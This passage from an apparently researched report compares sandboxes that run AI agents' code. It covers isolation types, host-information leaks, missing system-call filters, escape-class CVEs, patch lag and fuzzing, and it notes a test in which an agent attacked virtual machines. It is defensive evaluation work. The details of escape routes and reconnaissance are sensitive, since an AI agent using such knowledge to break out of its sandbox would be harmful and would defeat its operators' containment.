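| Daytona | 742 ms | 1,254 ms |
| Vercel | 1,852 ms | 3,333 ms |
| Modal | 2,437 ms | 2,347 ms (new sandbox from a saved snapshot) |
| Blaxel | 2,824 ms | 1,924 ms |

For eight of the other ten platforms, LogRocket gives the vendor's own description of its speed, labeled as such, and it gives no figure for the remaining two. LogRocket describes no test of isolation or network rules on any platform, so those parts of the comparison are only as reliable as the documents they are based on.

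LogRocket found E2B slightly faster than Daytona, which contradicts some common buying advice. *E2B, Daytona, Modal, and Sprites.dev* (Wondrasek, 2026) gives start-up times of 27 ms for Daytona and 150 ms for E2B, and recommends Daytona where speed matters most. LogRocket suggests that vendors often measure sandboxes that are already warm and close by, while a customer also waits for setup and for data to cross the network.

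The fastest platform in LogRocket's test uses microVMs, even though a microVM has to boot its own kernel, which LogRocket says usually takes longer than starting a container. Among these five services, a buyer doesn't seem to gain much speed by accepting a shared kernel.

### Containers or virtual machines in Daytona

Published descriptions of Daytona's isolation range from ordinary containers to a mixture of two kinds of virtual machine. Several come from companies that also sell sandboxes: Northflank, Blaxel, Tako VM and Novita, in its *AI Agent Sandbox Evaluation Guide*. Others come from Shankaran, who founded a voice-agent company, and from manveerc, in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*. Kata and Sysbox recur in these descriptions. Kata runs each container in a small virtual machine, while Sysbox strengthens a container that still shares the host's kernel.

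According to Daytona's *Sandboxes*, the company's sandboxes are Linux containers by default. Customers can choose a virtual machine instead by selecting a different snapshot, the saved image from which a sandbox starts. The daytona-small snapshot produces a container, and daytona-vm-small produces a virtual machine.

| Source | Description of Daytona | Compared with Daytona's documents |
|---|---|---|
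| Shankaran | A hybrid of Firecracker and Kata | Wrong about the default; the software behind the virtual machines is undecidable |
| Novita | Virtual machines started from snapshots | Wrong about the default, but available as an option |
| Wondrasek | A choice of Docker, Kata or Sysbox | Right that there is a choice; Kata and Sysbox undecidable |
| manveerc | Docker by default, Kata optional | Right about the default; Kata undecidable |
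| LogRocket | Docker by default, Kata or Sysbox optional | Right about the default; Kata and Sysbox undecidable |
| Cohen and Fogel | Container tier | Right about the default |
| Northflank | Docker containers with a shared kernel | Right about the default |
| Blaxel | Containers by default, Linux virtual machines available | Right |
| Tako VM | Mechanism not detailed in the documentation | Out of date on the type of isolation |

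The entries that can't be settled from the documents concern the isolation engine. Daytona explains that its containers have separate namespaces (their own views of the system) and fixed resource limits, and that its virtual machines have their own kernels, but it doesn't mention Firecracker, Kata or Sysbox. Measurements on a running installation can reveal more about the engine than the documents do.

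Daytona's wording may have caused some of the confusion. Its page describes every sandbox as having a "dedicated kernel" just before stating that the default is a container, which shares the host's kernel. The overview *Agent Sandboxing* also lists a dedicated kernel for each Daytona sandbox, but this is true only of Daytona's virtual machines.

Novita's table credits Daytona with both virtual machines and starts in under 90 milliseconds, but Daytona advertises that speed for its containers. A customer who wants the isolation of a virtual machine therefore cannot count on the speed. For the bug-fix task, the table's mistake could leave a company with weaker isolation than it thinks it bought.

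The tables also disagree about graphics processors (GPUs), which agents need for some machine-learning work. manveerc wrote in February 2026 that Daytona had none, and Novita repeated this in July. Daytona now offers them, so both entries are out of date, but its current documents don't show whether the entries were right when published. Daytona's GPU sandboxes are containers, so a customer who chooses one gives up the separate kernel.

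### Network rules in E2B and Daytona

According to Novita's guide, which describes its data as verified in July 2026, neither E2B nor Daytona's managed service lets customers set an allowlist for an individual sandbox. The guide recommends that buyers who must restrict egress run Daytona themselves or use Novita in their own cloud account.

This was wrong about E2B. By April 2026, E2B's interface reference already described a list of allowed addresses and domains for each sandbox. Daytona had a firewall for individual sandboxes by November 2025. *Network Policy*, from the agent-testing framework Harbor, also lists E2B and Daytona among the services that can run a sandbox with no network.

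Novita's statement is correct for customers on Daytona's two lower billing tiers, who can't override Daytona's list of permitted services. But Novita is wrong to describe open internet access as the default on those tiers, because the list restricts it.

Daytona's pages conflict on who can use domain rules. Its domain firewall announcement describes the feature as available to all Daytona organizations. The network guide excludes the lower tiers and adds that trying to change the policy on a running sandbox on those tiers returns an error. The guide is more specific and probably right, but a customer on a lower tier should test a rule before relying on it.

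Novita's table is also wrong about Novita's own product. It lists egress filtering as available only when customers run the product in their own cloud account, but Novita's documentation describes allowlists and denylists in the ordinary network settings, with no such condition.

The guide's account of secrets is also out of date. It describes environment variables as the recommended method on all three services and warns that an agent can forward any variable it can read. E2B and Daytona can now both keep a secret's real value outside the sandbox.

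### Why the tables disagree

Commercial interest explains part of this. Novita's mistake about its rivals supports its recommendation to buy Novita for most production work. Northflank describes Daytona's shared kernel, then offers its own microVMs. But a competitor's table isn't necessarily wrong, since Blaxel's description of Daytona is the most accurate of the nine. Commercial interest also doesn't explain why Novita left out a feature of its own product.

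Writers who don't sell sandboxes can still repeat a seller's arguments. Wondrasek repeatedly recommends Northflank, which is not one of the four products in the article's title. The article lists an H100 GPU at $2.74 an hour on Northflank and $3.95 on Modal, and describes the saving as 62–65%, but Northflank's price is only about 31% lower. The larger figure appears to come from a different comparison, in which Modal's price also includes CPUs, memory and storage.

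Published comparisons also present options as defaults. Novita describes Daytona's virtual machines as the standard product, although customers have to select them. The taxonomy does something similar on purpose when it scores E2B with every control set up. A table cell has little room to explain that a feature is optional, and a customer who keeps the default settings gets something different from what the cell describes.

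Wondrasek and LogRocket both list Docker, Kata and Sysbox for Daytona, and manveerc lists the first two, but none of them cites a source. They may have copied one another or all relied on an older description by Daytona, so their matching entries don't amount to three independent checks.

Other entries were probably correct when written. For example, E2B added its credential proxy after georgebuilds had scored the product. A date on a table helps readers spot outdated entries, but Novita's table was dated, and its entry on E2B's network rules was still at least three months behind E2B's own reference.

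## Five sandbox products measured on one server

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 24 May 2026) reports the same checks on five products installed on one server. The checks measured how much of a kernel hostile code could reach, what a sandbox revealed about its host, and which extra protections an operator could add. The rest of the study uses public records of patches, known flaws and testing.

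Three of the products use microVM engines. E2B uses Firecracker, arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, and microsandbox uses libkrun. gVisor, a userspace kernel, is both an engine and a product. The version of Daytona in the study runs containers with runc, Docker's default engine.

### How the study works

The server was a physical machine with 64 GB of memory, running Ubuntu 24.04. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested each sandbox in its default configuration. They used the self-hosted versions of E2B and Daytona. The hosted services may run different versions with different settings, and Daytona's hosted service uses a different container engine.

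Their threat model is one organisation running hostile code on machines it trusts. This fits a company that runs the bug-fixing agent on its own server and worries about a malicious package.

Each check in the study gets one of five verdicts: pass, fail, partial, inconclusive or skipped. An inconclusive check counts neither for nor against a product. For example, one check tests whether a program in the sandbox has the same privileges as the test program on the host. In arrakis and microsandbox, both programs had full root privileges. But root inside a microVM controls only the guest, so the researchers could infer nothing about the host from the match, and the verdict was inconclusive. They skipped the check for SELinux, a Linux access-control system, because Ubuntu uses an alternative called AppArmor.

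Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall score, because a company that mainly fears a sandbox escape would weigh the results differently from one that mainly fears slow patching. They also think a ranking would be premature until someone has tested the products' default settings, network controls and handling of secrets.

| Product | Isolation type | System calls the filter allows | Different calls seen, light and heavy job | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks |
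|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | 55 | 13 and 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | No filter | 22 and 25 | 11 | 0 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | Filter on 32 of 33 threads; number unknown | 5 and 8 | 12 | 1 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 84 | 33 and 41 | 5 | 2 |
| Daytona | Container | No filter | 57 and 62 | 11 | 10 |

### System calls and risky kernel features

A system-call filter lists the system calls a program may make, and the kernel refuses all others. On E2B, the filter applies to Firecracker, the program on the host that runs the virtual machine. If an attacker breaks out of the guest and takes over Firecracker, the filter limits them to 55 different system calls to the host's kernel. gVisor applies the same kind of filter to Sentry, its userspace kernel, and allows 84.

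Both lists are short compared with Docker's default filter for an ordinary container, which allows 361 calls without conditions. microsandbox and Daytona have no filter. This is worse for Daytona, because code in its container calls the host's kernel directly and can use more than 400 calls. In microsandbox, an attacker has to escape from the virtual machine before the missing filter makes a difference.

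Most engines make far fewer different calls on the host than the filter allows. The researchers recorded each engine's calls during two jobs, each repeated a hundred times. The light job printed a line of text, and the heavy one loaded two Python data libraries. Firecracker made 13 different calls in each job, while the Daytona container made 57 in the light job and 62 in the heavy one.

The total number of system calls is a poor measure of a sandbox's exposure. gVisor made about 1.3 million during the heavy job and Firecracker about 17,000, but that doesn't make gVisor almost 80 times as exposed. Firecracker runs the program in a microVM, where the guest's kernel handles the program's calls, so a recording made on the host doesn't include them.

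For the next measurement, the researchers chose 14 kernel features associated with past attacks in which code gained extra privileges or escaped a container. Nine are system calls, three are device files, and two are control files that sandboxed code should not be able to change. They counted a feature as reachable if the kernel passed a request to the code that implements that feature. An attack on a reachable feature might still fail, for instance because the kernel already has the relevant fix.

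gVisor has the lowest count, 5, partly because Sentry doesn't implement some of the features, which is also why some programs fail on it. The count is 7 for E2B, 11 for microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 for arrakis.

microsandbox and Daytona have the same count but not the same exposure. The test runs inside the sandbox, where Daytona's code reaches the host's kernel and microsandbox's code reaches the guest's.

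The kernel and disk image that E2B puts in the guest seem a likelier cause of its low count than Firecracker's filter, to which Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute it. The filter restricts Firecracker itself, not the calls that programs make to the guest's kernel. The count is therefore more useful for comparing microVM products with one another than with containers.

arrakis has the highest count even though its engine made the fewest kinds of call on the host. One reason is that ordinary programs in an arrakis sandbox can use the processor's virtualization features. They could probably start a virtual machine inside the sandbox, although the researchers only made read-only queries and did not try it. This gives hostile code another complicated part of the kernel to attack. Removing the access would lower the count to 11.

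The researchers couldn't tell whether arrakis exposes this feature on purpose, but some operators do want it. iximiuz Labs, which runs online practice environments, hesitated to adopt Cloud Hypervisor because its extra capabilities bring a larger attack surface. Offering virtual machines inside virtual machines also meant running the engine with more privileges on the host. iximiuz Labs decided the benefit was worth the risk.

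Counting the device files in a sandbox can also mislead. Daytona's container lists 268 and gVisor's sandbox lists 15, but a program in Daytona could open only 4 of the 25 that the researchers sampled, compared with 24 of 25 in arrakis.

### Checking every thread in arrakis

A running program can have several threads, which do different jobs at the same time. Linux records a separate filter status for each thread, so a test that checks only one may give the wrong result for the whole program.

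This happened with arrakis, because Cloud Hypervisor's first thread has no filter and the researchers checked only that thread in earlier runs. They grouped arrakis with microsandbox, as a product whose operator would have to add a filter. When they checked all 33 threads, they found filters on the other 32 and changed the verdict to a pass. Checking every thread also confirmed the results for the other products. All 5 of E2B's threads and all 30 of gVisor's had filters, while none of microsandbox's 16 or Daytona's 15 did.

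The 32 threads run the virtual processors and the virtual disk and network devices, which handle data that the guest controls. An attack from the guest is more likely to reach these threads than the first thread, which mainly manages the others.

The researchers' tool couldn't extract the list of allowed system calls from arrakis's filtered threads, so the study doesn't show whether arrakis's filter is as strict as E2B's. The unfiltered first thread may also still be a weakness, because threads in one program share memory.

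### Why a container reveals its host

The leakage test ran 28 checks in each product, comparing what a program in the sandbox could read with the true values on the host. All 140 checks ran within 401 milliseconds, so the host had little time to change between products.

E2B and microsandbox leaked nothing about the host. arrakis revealed the host's processor model, and gVisor revealed its total memory and product name. Daytona leaked all of these details, plus the kernel version, the processor's microcode revision, the list of hardware interrupts, and the disks' partitions, activity, model and serial numbers.

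Linux programs read such details from special files that the kernel fills in when a program opens them. A microVM has its own kernel, which describes the virtual hardware it was given. A container has no kernel of its own, so the host's kernel fills in the files. Linux can give each container a separate hostname, network and set of mounted files, and Daytona passed the checks on those. Linux has no similar mechanism for the processor model or the kernel version. A container engine can hide some of the files or put false values in them, but code in the container still runs on the host's kernel and may be able to identify it in other ways.

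An attacker can use the kernel version and microcode revision to work out which fixes the host lacks, and code can use a disk's serial number to recognise the same machine from another sandbox. None of the leaked details lets code out of a sandbox. In the bug-fix task, a malicious install script could learn about the server from these leaks, but they would not give it the repository token.

The number of leaks is a poor measure of how strong the isolation is. arrakis leaks the processor model because of a default setting that the operator can change. gVisor's two leaks come from gaps in its imitation of Linux that its developers could fill. Most of Daytona's leaks come from sharing a kernel, so they are harder to remove.

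Daytona's total also depends on the state of the server. In an earlier run, a virtual disk left over from previous work made the host's list of partitions differ from the container's, so the partition check found no leak. If the other results were the same, the total for that run was nine.

This matters for the grades that Andronchik and Lokhmakov give for resistance to reconnaissance. A product with no leaks qualifies, one with one or two qualifies with caveats, and one with ten or more does not qualify. No grade covers three to nine leaks, where Daytona would apparently have landed in the earlier run. The thresholds seem to have been chosen to fit the results, so the list of leaked details is more informative than the grade.

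### Protections an operator cannot add

Linux offers several ways to restrict a program further, and an operator may want to add them around a sandbox in case the main isolation fails. The study looked at seven:

- a system-call filter
- AppArmor, which limits a program to the actions in its profile
- SELinux, which does a similar job on other Linux systems
- user namespaces, which can make root in a sandbox an unprivileged user on the host
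- removal of some of root's special powers
- a setting that stops a program from gaining new privileges
- a limit on the number of processes

The researchers checked whether each one was on by default. If it wasn't, they read the product's source code to see whether an operator could add it through configuration. The table leaves out SELinux, which they could not test on Ubuntu.

| Product | On by default | Operator can add | Requires changing the source code |
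|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E2B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| arrakis | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Daytona | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| microsandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The numbers in the "On by default" column are not comparable across isolation types. gVisor scores 4, but it relies on those four protections to confine Sentry, so they are part of its basic isolation. In a microVM, the same protections are a second barrier behind the virtual machine. microsandbox scores 0 because it has none of them, but it still runs code inside a virtual machine, which isn't one of the seven items counted.

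The last column is better for comparison because it shows how much each product prevents its operator from adding protection. Daytona prevents the most. Four of its five cases occur because its runner, the component that starts sandboxes, always starts the container in privileged mode. According to Red Hat, the container engine launches a container in this mode without any further security lockdown.

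In Daytona, privileged mode switches off Docker's system-call filter and AppArmor, rules out user namespaces, and lets programs gain new privileges. The operator can't reverse any of this in a settings file, because privileged mode is hard-coded in the runner. The underlying engine, runc, supports all seven protections, so another product that uses it could allow them.

Separately, a request for a new Daytona sandbox can specify limits on processors, graphics processors, memory and storage, but it has no field for the number of processes. Adding one would be a small change. Removing privileged mode would take much more work because other parts of the runner rely on the privileges it grants.

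Daytona's only default protection is that the container's first process starts without root's special powers, but privileged mode can give those powers back to the program that the agent runs.

gVisor's one closed protection is AppArmor. If an operator sets an AppArmor profile through Docker, gVisor discards it without a warning, and the operator may believe that it is in force. User namespaces were off by default in all five products, and each engine's process ran as the host's real root user. An attacker who took over the engine would therefore start from a powerful account, unless another restriction got in the way.

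The "Operator can add" column is the least certain, because the researchers did not switch the protections on and check that the sandboxes still worked. They are especially unsure about user namespaces in the three microVM products, because a microVM engine needs access to the host's virtualization features and a user namespace may remove that access.

### Daytona's rented service

These results come from the self-hosted version of Daytona. Daytona's *Security Exhibit*, which covers the hosted platform, says that platform uses Sysbox and gives every sandbox user namespaces. Root in a sandbox is therefore an unprivileged user on the host, and each sandbox has its own range of user IDs, so a process that escapes from one should have no rights over the others. Sysbox also hides some information about the host. Several comparison tables list Sysbox for Daytona without citing a source, and this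 document supports them.

Docker's *How does it work?* describes Sysbox as a modified version of runc. Docker uses Sysbox in its desktop product and says it stops even privileged containers from breaking into other containers or the surrounding virtual machine. Privileged mode is therefore probably less dangerous on Daytona's rented service than on the test server, and there may be fewer leaks. But Sysbox containers still share the host's kernel.

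Copy Fail, a kernel flaw disclosed on 29 April 2026, affected the rented service for this reason. The flaw let an ordinary process alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) reports that code in a sandbox could reach the flaw and, on machines with several customers, could affect file contents that other customers' sandboxes read. The company observed no escape to the host in its own tests. It patched the remaining machines or disabled the affected part of the kernel within 12 hours, replaced the machines' credentials and paused new sign-ups in the meantime. It found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

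Sysbox was not breached in this case, but customers were still exposed to one another. A microVM product would normally have limited the damage to one guest, because each guest has its own in-memory copies of files.

### Attacks, shared hosting, networks and secrets

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured what hostile code can reach, but they did not try to break out of any sandbox. An attacker would still have to find a usable flaw in what the code can reach. They decided against replaying published attacks because a replay tests one attack rather than a whole class of flaw, and most engines would pass only because they lack the flawed component. The Trail of Bits test, in which an agent attacked virtual machines, is better evidence of what a capable attacker can do, though it covers fewer products.

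The study also leaves out attacks between customers. Its threat model would not cover the danger Copy Fail poses to other customers, even though the study measured the shared kernel that made Copy Fail possible.

None of the three measurements covers outgoing traffic, so E2B's zero leaks refer to details of the host, not to a company's source code. The researchers plan a second part on network controls, secrets, default settings and programming interfaces.

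Daytona's *Trust Center* describes a flaw that these measurements would miss. When a customer used Daytona's own tools inside a sandbox with an API credential, anyone with command-line access to that sandbox could read the credential from memory. The flaw affected customers who used Daytona's default snapshot or a custom one that allowed root access. Daytona fixed it on 9 April 2026, within five hours of learning about it. The company found no evidence of theft, but the use of stolen credentials would have looked like normal traffic in its logs, so it told affected customers to replace their keys.

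### Daytona and arrakis since the study

On 11 June 2026, less than three weeks after the study's date, Daytona (2026) announced that it was closing the source code of its production system. The company argued that AI can now search public code for flaws faster than any human team, and that this risk is unacceptable for software meant to contain hostile code. The old public repository remains available, but Daytona no longer maintains it.

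A company that installs the public version today therefore probably still gets the privileged setting and would have to edit the code to remove it. The change also makes the rented service harder to check. The researchers found the setting by reading Daytona's source code, but outsiders can no longer read the code that Daytona runs.

Daytona has published other security material since then, but its Trust Center notices contain no reply to the study. The notices list an October 2026 white paper on Daytona's isolation design, threat model, network controls and handling of secrets. They also list an independent audit report from July, which found that the company's security controls had worked as intended. The audit covered matters such as staff access and incident response from December 2025 to March 2026, before the study appeared.

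arrakis seems to have been inactive even before the researchers tested it. ecosyste.ms' *Arrakis*, a repository record last updated in January 2026, gives 2 June 2025 as the date of the latest code change. Its only founder has since joined OpenAI, according to AI Engineer's *Arrakis*. Andronchik and Lokhmakov planned to tell the maintainers about the exposed virtualization features before publication, and the study records no response. Operators who still use arrakis may have to close off that access themselves.

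## Patches, known flaws and testing in the same five products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov used public records to examine two things the server tests don't show: how many flaws there are in the code an attacker can reach, and how long operators wait for fixes. The records include vulnerability databases, release histories, source code and testing dashboards, and most concern engines rather than products. The versions and delays below are as of about 21 May 2026, when the two finished collecting this evidence.

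### Published flaws over two years

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. The researchers counted each engine's CVEs from 20 May 2024 to 20 May 2026 and sorted them by the harm they could do. An escape-class flaw could let code cross from the sandbox to the host. A host leak reveals information about the host, and an internal escape gives code more power inside the sandbox than it should have.

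| Engine | Product | CVEs | Escape-class | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Daytona | 4 | 4 | None |
| gVisor | gVisor | 3 | 0 | 2 host leaks, 1 internal escape |
| Firecracker | E2B | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | arrakis | 2 | 1 | 1 host leak |
| libkrun | microsandbox | 0 | 0 | None |

Seven of the 11 flaws could let code in the sandbox reach the host, but they are not equally serious. The researchers call one of the four runc flaws "limited". They call one Firecracker flaw and the Cloud Hypervisor flaw "potential" escapes because code in the guest could corrupt the engine's memory on the host, but nobody had published a complete attack.

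runc's flaws follow a pattern. Over its whole history, 13 of its 16 CVEs are escape-class. Three of the recent ones came out on the same day, 5 November 2025, and resemble older mistakes in how runc sets up a container's file systems. gVisor's only recorded escape-class flaw dates from 2018.

The researchers had expected to find no published escape from Firecracker, and they describe its two flaws from 2026 as the first of their class. "First in several years" would be more accurate, because their own history of Firecracker includes a "potential" escape from before 2021. Firecracker's short list of permitted system calls did not prevent either of the 2026 flaws, because both were in Firecracker's own software.

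These counts are too small to rank the engines by, and a higher count can mean that more people are looking for flaws. Severity scores are not much more reliable. Cloud Hypervisor's host leak is scored 7.2 out of 10 in one official record and 9.1 in another. The records differ only on whether an attacker needs local access or can attack over a network.

The Linux kernel had roughly 3,500 CVEs in the same two years, more than 300 times as many as the five engines together. That total keeps growing because the kernel's developers add entries for past months. The count for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 between two searches about six weeks apart.

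Kernel flaws such as Copy Fail matter most for Daytona, because code in its containers calls the host's kernel directly. They are therefore probably a larger part of Daytona's risk than runc's four CVEs.

### Why zero means unmeasured for libkrun

libkrun has no published CVEs at all. Its developers may have written flawless software, but that is unlikely for a program of about 72,000 lines, not much shorter than Firecracker's 85,000. They may also have fixed flaws without asking for CVEs, or nobody may have looked very hard.

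Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the last explanation is the most likely. GitHub stars are a rough sign of public attention, and libkrun has about 2,100 compared with Firecracker's 34,200. The researchers found no public fuzzing (automated testing with malformed inputs) of libkrun and no academic study of its security, so they leave it out of their CVE ranking.

A count of zero known flaws can also result from searching the wrong database. The researchers had planned to rely mainly on OSV.dev, which combines several catalogues of flaws, but it returned nothing for four of the five engines. Three of those four do have CVEs, which the researchers found in other databases and in the projects' own security notices.

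A company that chooses microsandbox therefore has little evidence about how many flaws remain in the engine.

### How long a fix takes to arrive

Researchers usually report a flaw to an engine's developers privately, and the developers publish it together with the fix. Flaw and fix became public on the same day for every recorded CVE in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor and for 15 of runc's 16. The fix for the remaining runc CVE came 26 days after the flaw became public. These delays show little about how fast the developers worked, because they leave out the time spent preparing a fix before the flaw was published.

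The longer wait comes after the engine developers release a fix. A product usually ships with one fixed engine version, called a pin, so its users get the fix only when someone updates the pin. Patch lag is the time between the fix's release and its arrival in the product.

arrakis shows why patch lag differs from the age of a pin. Its developers pinned Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 on 4 February 2025. Cloud Hypervisor released the fix for its escape-class flaw on 14 May 2026, when the pin was 464 days old. But arrakis had not gone without the fix for 464 days, because until then there was no fix to install. By 21 May it had lacked the fix for seven days. It had lacked the fix for the host leak for much longer.

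| Product and flaw | Pin set | Age of pin on 21 May 2026 | Fix released | Time without the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis, escape-class flaw | 4 Feb 2025 | 471 days | 14 May 2026 | 7 days |
| arrakis, host leak | 4 Feb 2025 | 471 days | 20 Feb 2026 | 90 days |
| E2B self-hosted, escape-class flaw | 17 Apr 2025 | 399 days | 7 Apr 2026 | 44 days |

The age of the pin still suggests whether a fix will ever arrive. Cloud Hypervisor published 12 releases while arrakis stayed on the same one. The researchers blame the lack of an update policy, because the version number is set in an installation script and nothing changes it automatically. A simpler explanation is that nobody was maintaining arrakis, whose last recorded code change came months before either fix existed.

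E2B is an active company, so its old default version of Firecracker is harder to explain. By the researchers' count, the default for self-hosted installations had not changed for 399 days. E2B had published two newer Firecracker builds in May 2026, but the default installation didn't use them. One of the builds fixed a problem with saving and restoring sandboxes, but the researchers didn't find the April security fix in either.

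The researchers couldn't determine whether E2B had fixed the other Firecracker flaw. E2B modifies Firecracker, and its release notes don't list the security fixes it has copied from later versions. A version number alone may therefore make a product look less patched than it is.

E2B doesn't publish the Firecracker version that its cloud service runs. The cloud service may get fixes before or after the self-hosted version does. Operators of the self-hosted version can look up the pinned Firecracker version and change it, while cloud customers have to ask E2B.

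### Rolling releases and bundled engines

gVisor has no separate pin, because the engine is the product. Its developers publish new versions continuously, and an operator who installs the latest one gets every fix they have released.

gVisor's developers also tend to publish a CVE long after they fix the flaw. For the four CVEs published since 2023, the fix was available 165 to 458 days earlier. This suits operators who update regularly, but one who updates only when a CVE appears could run a vulnerable version for more than a year, while anyone can read the fix in gVisor's public code. One of the four fixes, which replaced weak random numbers in gVisor's network code, was incomplete, and in April 2026 the developers had to extend it to five more places.

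Daytona's result depends on how the operator installs it. Its instructions call for Docker's own packages, which include runc. The runc version in those packages in May 2026 had fixes for all four recent flaws, so the researchers rated Daytona as current.

Two weeks earlier they had given Daytona the worst possible verdict because they assumed that operators would install runc from Ubuntu's archive. Ubuntu had declined to add the three November 2025 fixes there because it considered the changes too intrusive. An operator who uses that archive instead of following Daytona's instructions still gets the vulnerable version.

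The corrected verdict may be too generous. According to another part of the study, Daytona runs a second copy of Docker inside its runner. That copy would use the runc version that comes with the runner, but the evidence for the verdict seems to concern the Docker packages on the server, so updating the server might leave the sandboxes on an older runc. This matters more since June 2026, when Daytona stopped maintaining the public version.

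microsandbox updates libkrun every one to three months. The researchers rate it as current too, although libkrun has no published flaws against which to measure a lag.

The products with stronger isolation were not always patched more quickly. arrakis runs the agent's code in a virtual machine but had gone 90 days without a serious fix, while Daytona uses the weakest type of isolation in the study and appeared to be up to date.

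### Fuzzing

Patches fix known flaws, and fuzzing is a way to find more. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and checks for crashes and other errors. Developers connect the fuzzer to each part of the program through a small piece of code called a harness.

In continuous fuzzing, the fuzzer runs for months or years. It tests new code as developers add it and saves inputs that reached parts of the program that earlier inputs hadn't, so later runs can build on them. If the results appear on a public dashboard, outsiders can check that the testing is happening. Andronchik and Lokhmakov divide the engines and the Linux kernel into three tiers.

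| Tier | Software | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous fuzzing with a public dashboard | gVisor, Linux kernel | Both have dashboards for syzkaller, a fuzzer that tests system calls |
| Harnesses, but no continuous fuzzing by the project itself | Cloud Hypervisor, runc | Cloud Hypervisor has 18 harnesses; runc has two, which an outside service runs |
| No public fuzzing | Firecracker, libkrun | Firecracker has a setting to help outside fuzzers, but no fuzzer; libkrun has neither |

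runc's place in the middle tier is debatable. The outside service is OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers continuously for open-source projects. But runc's two harnesses cover only how it reads user details and a common data format, not the file-system setup where its escape-class flaws keep appearing. Moving runc up a tier would give it credit for testing the wrong code.

None of the three microVM engines had continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor had fuzzing harnesses but didn't run them; its automated checks only confirmed that they still compiled after each code change. The researchers expected to find an established fuzzing programme for Firecracker but found none in its public code. Their search of libkrun's code for "fuzz" returned five results, all names of variables related to its graphical display.

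gVisor may also have been easier to fuzz because it answers the same system calls as Linux, so its developers could use an existing Linux kernel fuzzer. A microVM engine mainly exposes virtual disks, network cards and other devices, which need their own test harnesses. Academic work on fuzzing virtual machines has concentrated on QEMU, an older and larger program. Amazon, which develops Firecracker, probably fuzzes it privately, but the tiers reflect only what an outsider can verify.

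Cloud Hypervisor's escape-class flaw was in the virtual disk, which one of the 18 unused harnesses covers. An outside auditor from Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, found the flaw by hand. Running the harness might have found it earlier, though nobody has shown that it would. The researchers suggest first running all 18 harnesses every night, and joining OSS-Fuzz in the long term.

They also traced how people had discovered five recent CVEs in Cloud Hypervisor and gVisor, and saw no sign that a fuzzer had found any of them. This is weak evidence that fuzzing is ineffective, because when gVisor's fuzzer catches a flaw early, the developers can fix it without publishing a CVE. Published CVEs are therefore mostly flaws that the fuzzer missed.

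### The qualification table

The researchers group their measurements and records under four questions for an operator: how hard it is to escape to the host, how much sandboxed code can learn about the host, whether the operator can add further protections, and whether fixes arrive promptly.

| Product | Escape | Information about the host | Added protections | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | With caveats | With caveats | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
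| E2B, self-hosted | With caveats | Qualifies | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| E2B, cloud | With caveats | Qualifies | Qualifies | Does not qualify (version not public) |
| microsandbox | With caveats | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| gVisor | Qualifies | With caveats | With caveats | Qualifies |
| Daytona | Does not qualify | Does not qualify | Does not qualify | Qualifies |

No product gets a full pass on all four questions. microsandbox has the most, with three, but the researchers warn against calling it the best overall. Its one caveat is the lack of evidence about flaws in libkrun, which also makes its pass for fixing flaws promptly hard to interpret.

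### Testing the cut-offs on escape

An engine fully passes the escape test if it had no escape-class CVE in the two-year window and has either continuous fuzzing or a strict system-call filter. The result depends heavily on the date of the assessment. In December 2025, Firecracker had gone more than two years without an escape-class CVE and had a strict filter, so E2B would have fully passed. The flaws that later ruled out a full pass were probably already in the code. With a window reaching back to 2018, gVisor's flaw from that year would count against it.

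Daytona fails because runc had at least three escape-class CVEs and the container can reach the host's kernel without a filter. But three of runc's four flaws were disclosed together and have similar causes. If those three were counted as one incident, runc's total would drop to two and Daytona would no longer meet the rule for failing. It might qualify with caveats, since the researchers accept fast patching as a mitigating factor.

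The rule also ignores whether the product still has the flaw. arrakis and self-hosted E2B each shipped an engine with a published escape-class flaw, and both qualify with caveats. Daytona fails, even though the researchers believe it shipped the fixes for all four of its flaws. A rule that counted only unpatched flaws would lower the grades of arrakis and self-hosted E2B. Daytona still wouldn't be a strong choice against hostile code, because of its shared kernel.

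### Testing the other cut-offs

Daytona has ten leaks of information about the host, which put it last in that category under any sensible cut-off. Its failing grade for added protections is less certain. A product fails if its design rules out three or more protections. Daytona's rules out five, but four of those are due to privileged mode. If the study counted causes instead of protections, Daytona would have two, a number for which the study has no grade, though it would still come last.

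The verdicts on fixes would change most under a different rule. A product fails here if its pinned version is frozen, no matter how long any particular fix has been missing. An operator could reasonably set a limit on how long a fix can be missing instead.

| Rule for failing on 21 May 2026 | arrakis | E2B, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| The pin is frozen (the study's rule) | Fails | Fails |
| An escape-class fix has been missing for over 30 days | Passes (7 days) | Fails (44 days) |
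| An escape-class fix has been missing for over 60 days | Passes (7 days) | Passes (44 days) |
| Any high-severity fix has been missing for over 60 days | Fails (90 days) | Passes (44 days) |

The second rule perversely passes an apparently abandoned project, because that project's latest serious flaw had only just become public, and fails one whose developers are still working on it. A good rule would probably combine a time limit with some evidence that developers still update the pinned version.

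E2B's cloud service fails because outsiders can't see which version it runs. Its result should be "unknown" by the standard the researchers applied to inconclusive checks in the server tests.

gVisor stays ahead of Daytona on escape under all these changes, and Daytona stays last on leaks and added protections. The three microVM products change places easily, so an operator choosing among them should look at the individual flaws and dates instead of the grades.

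### Agents as attackers

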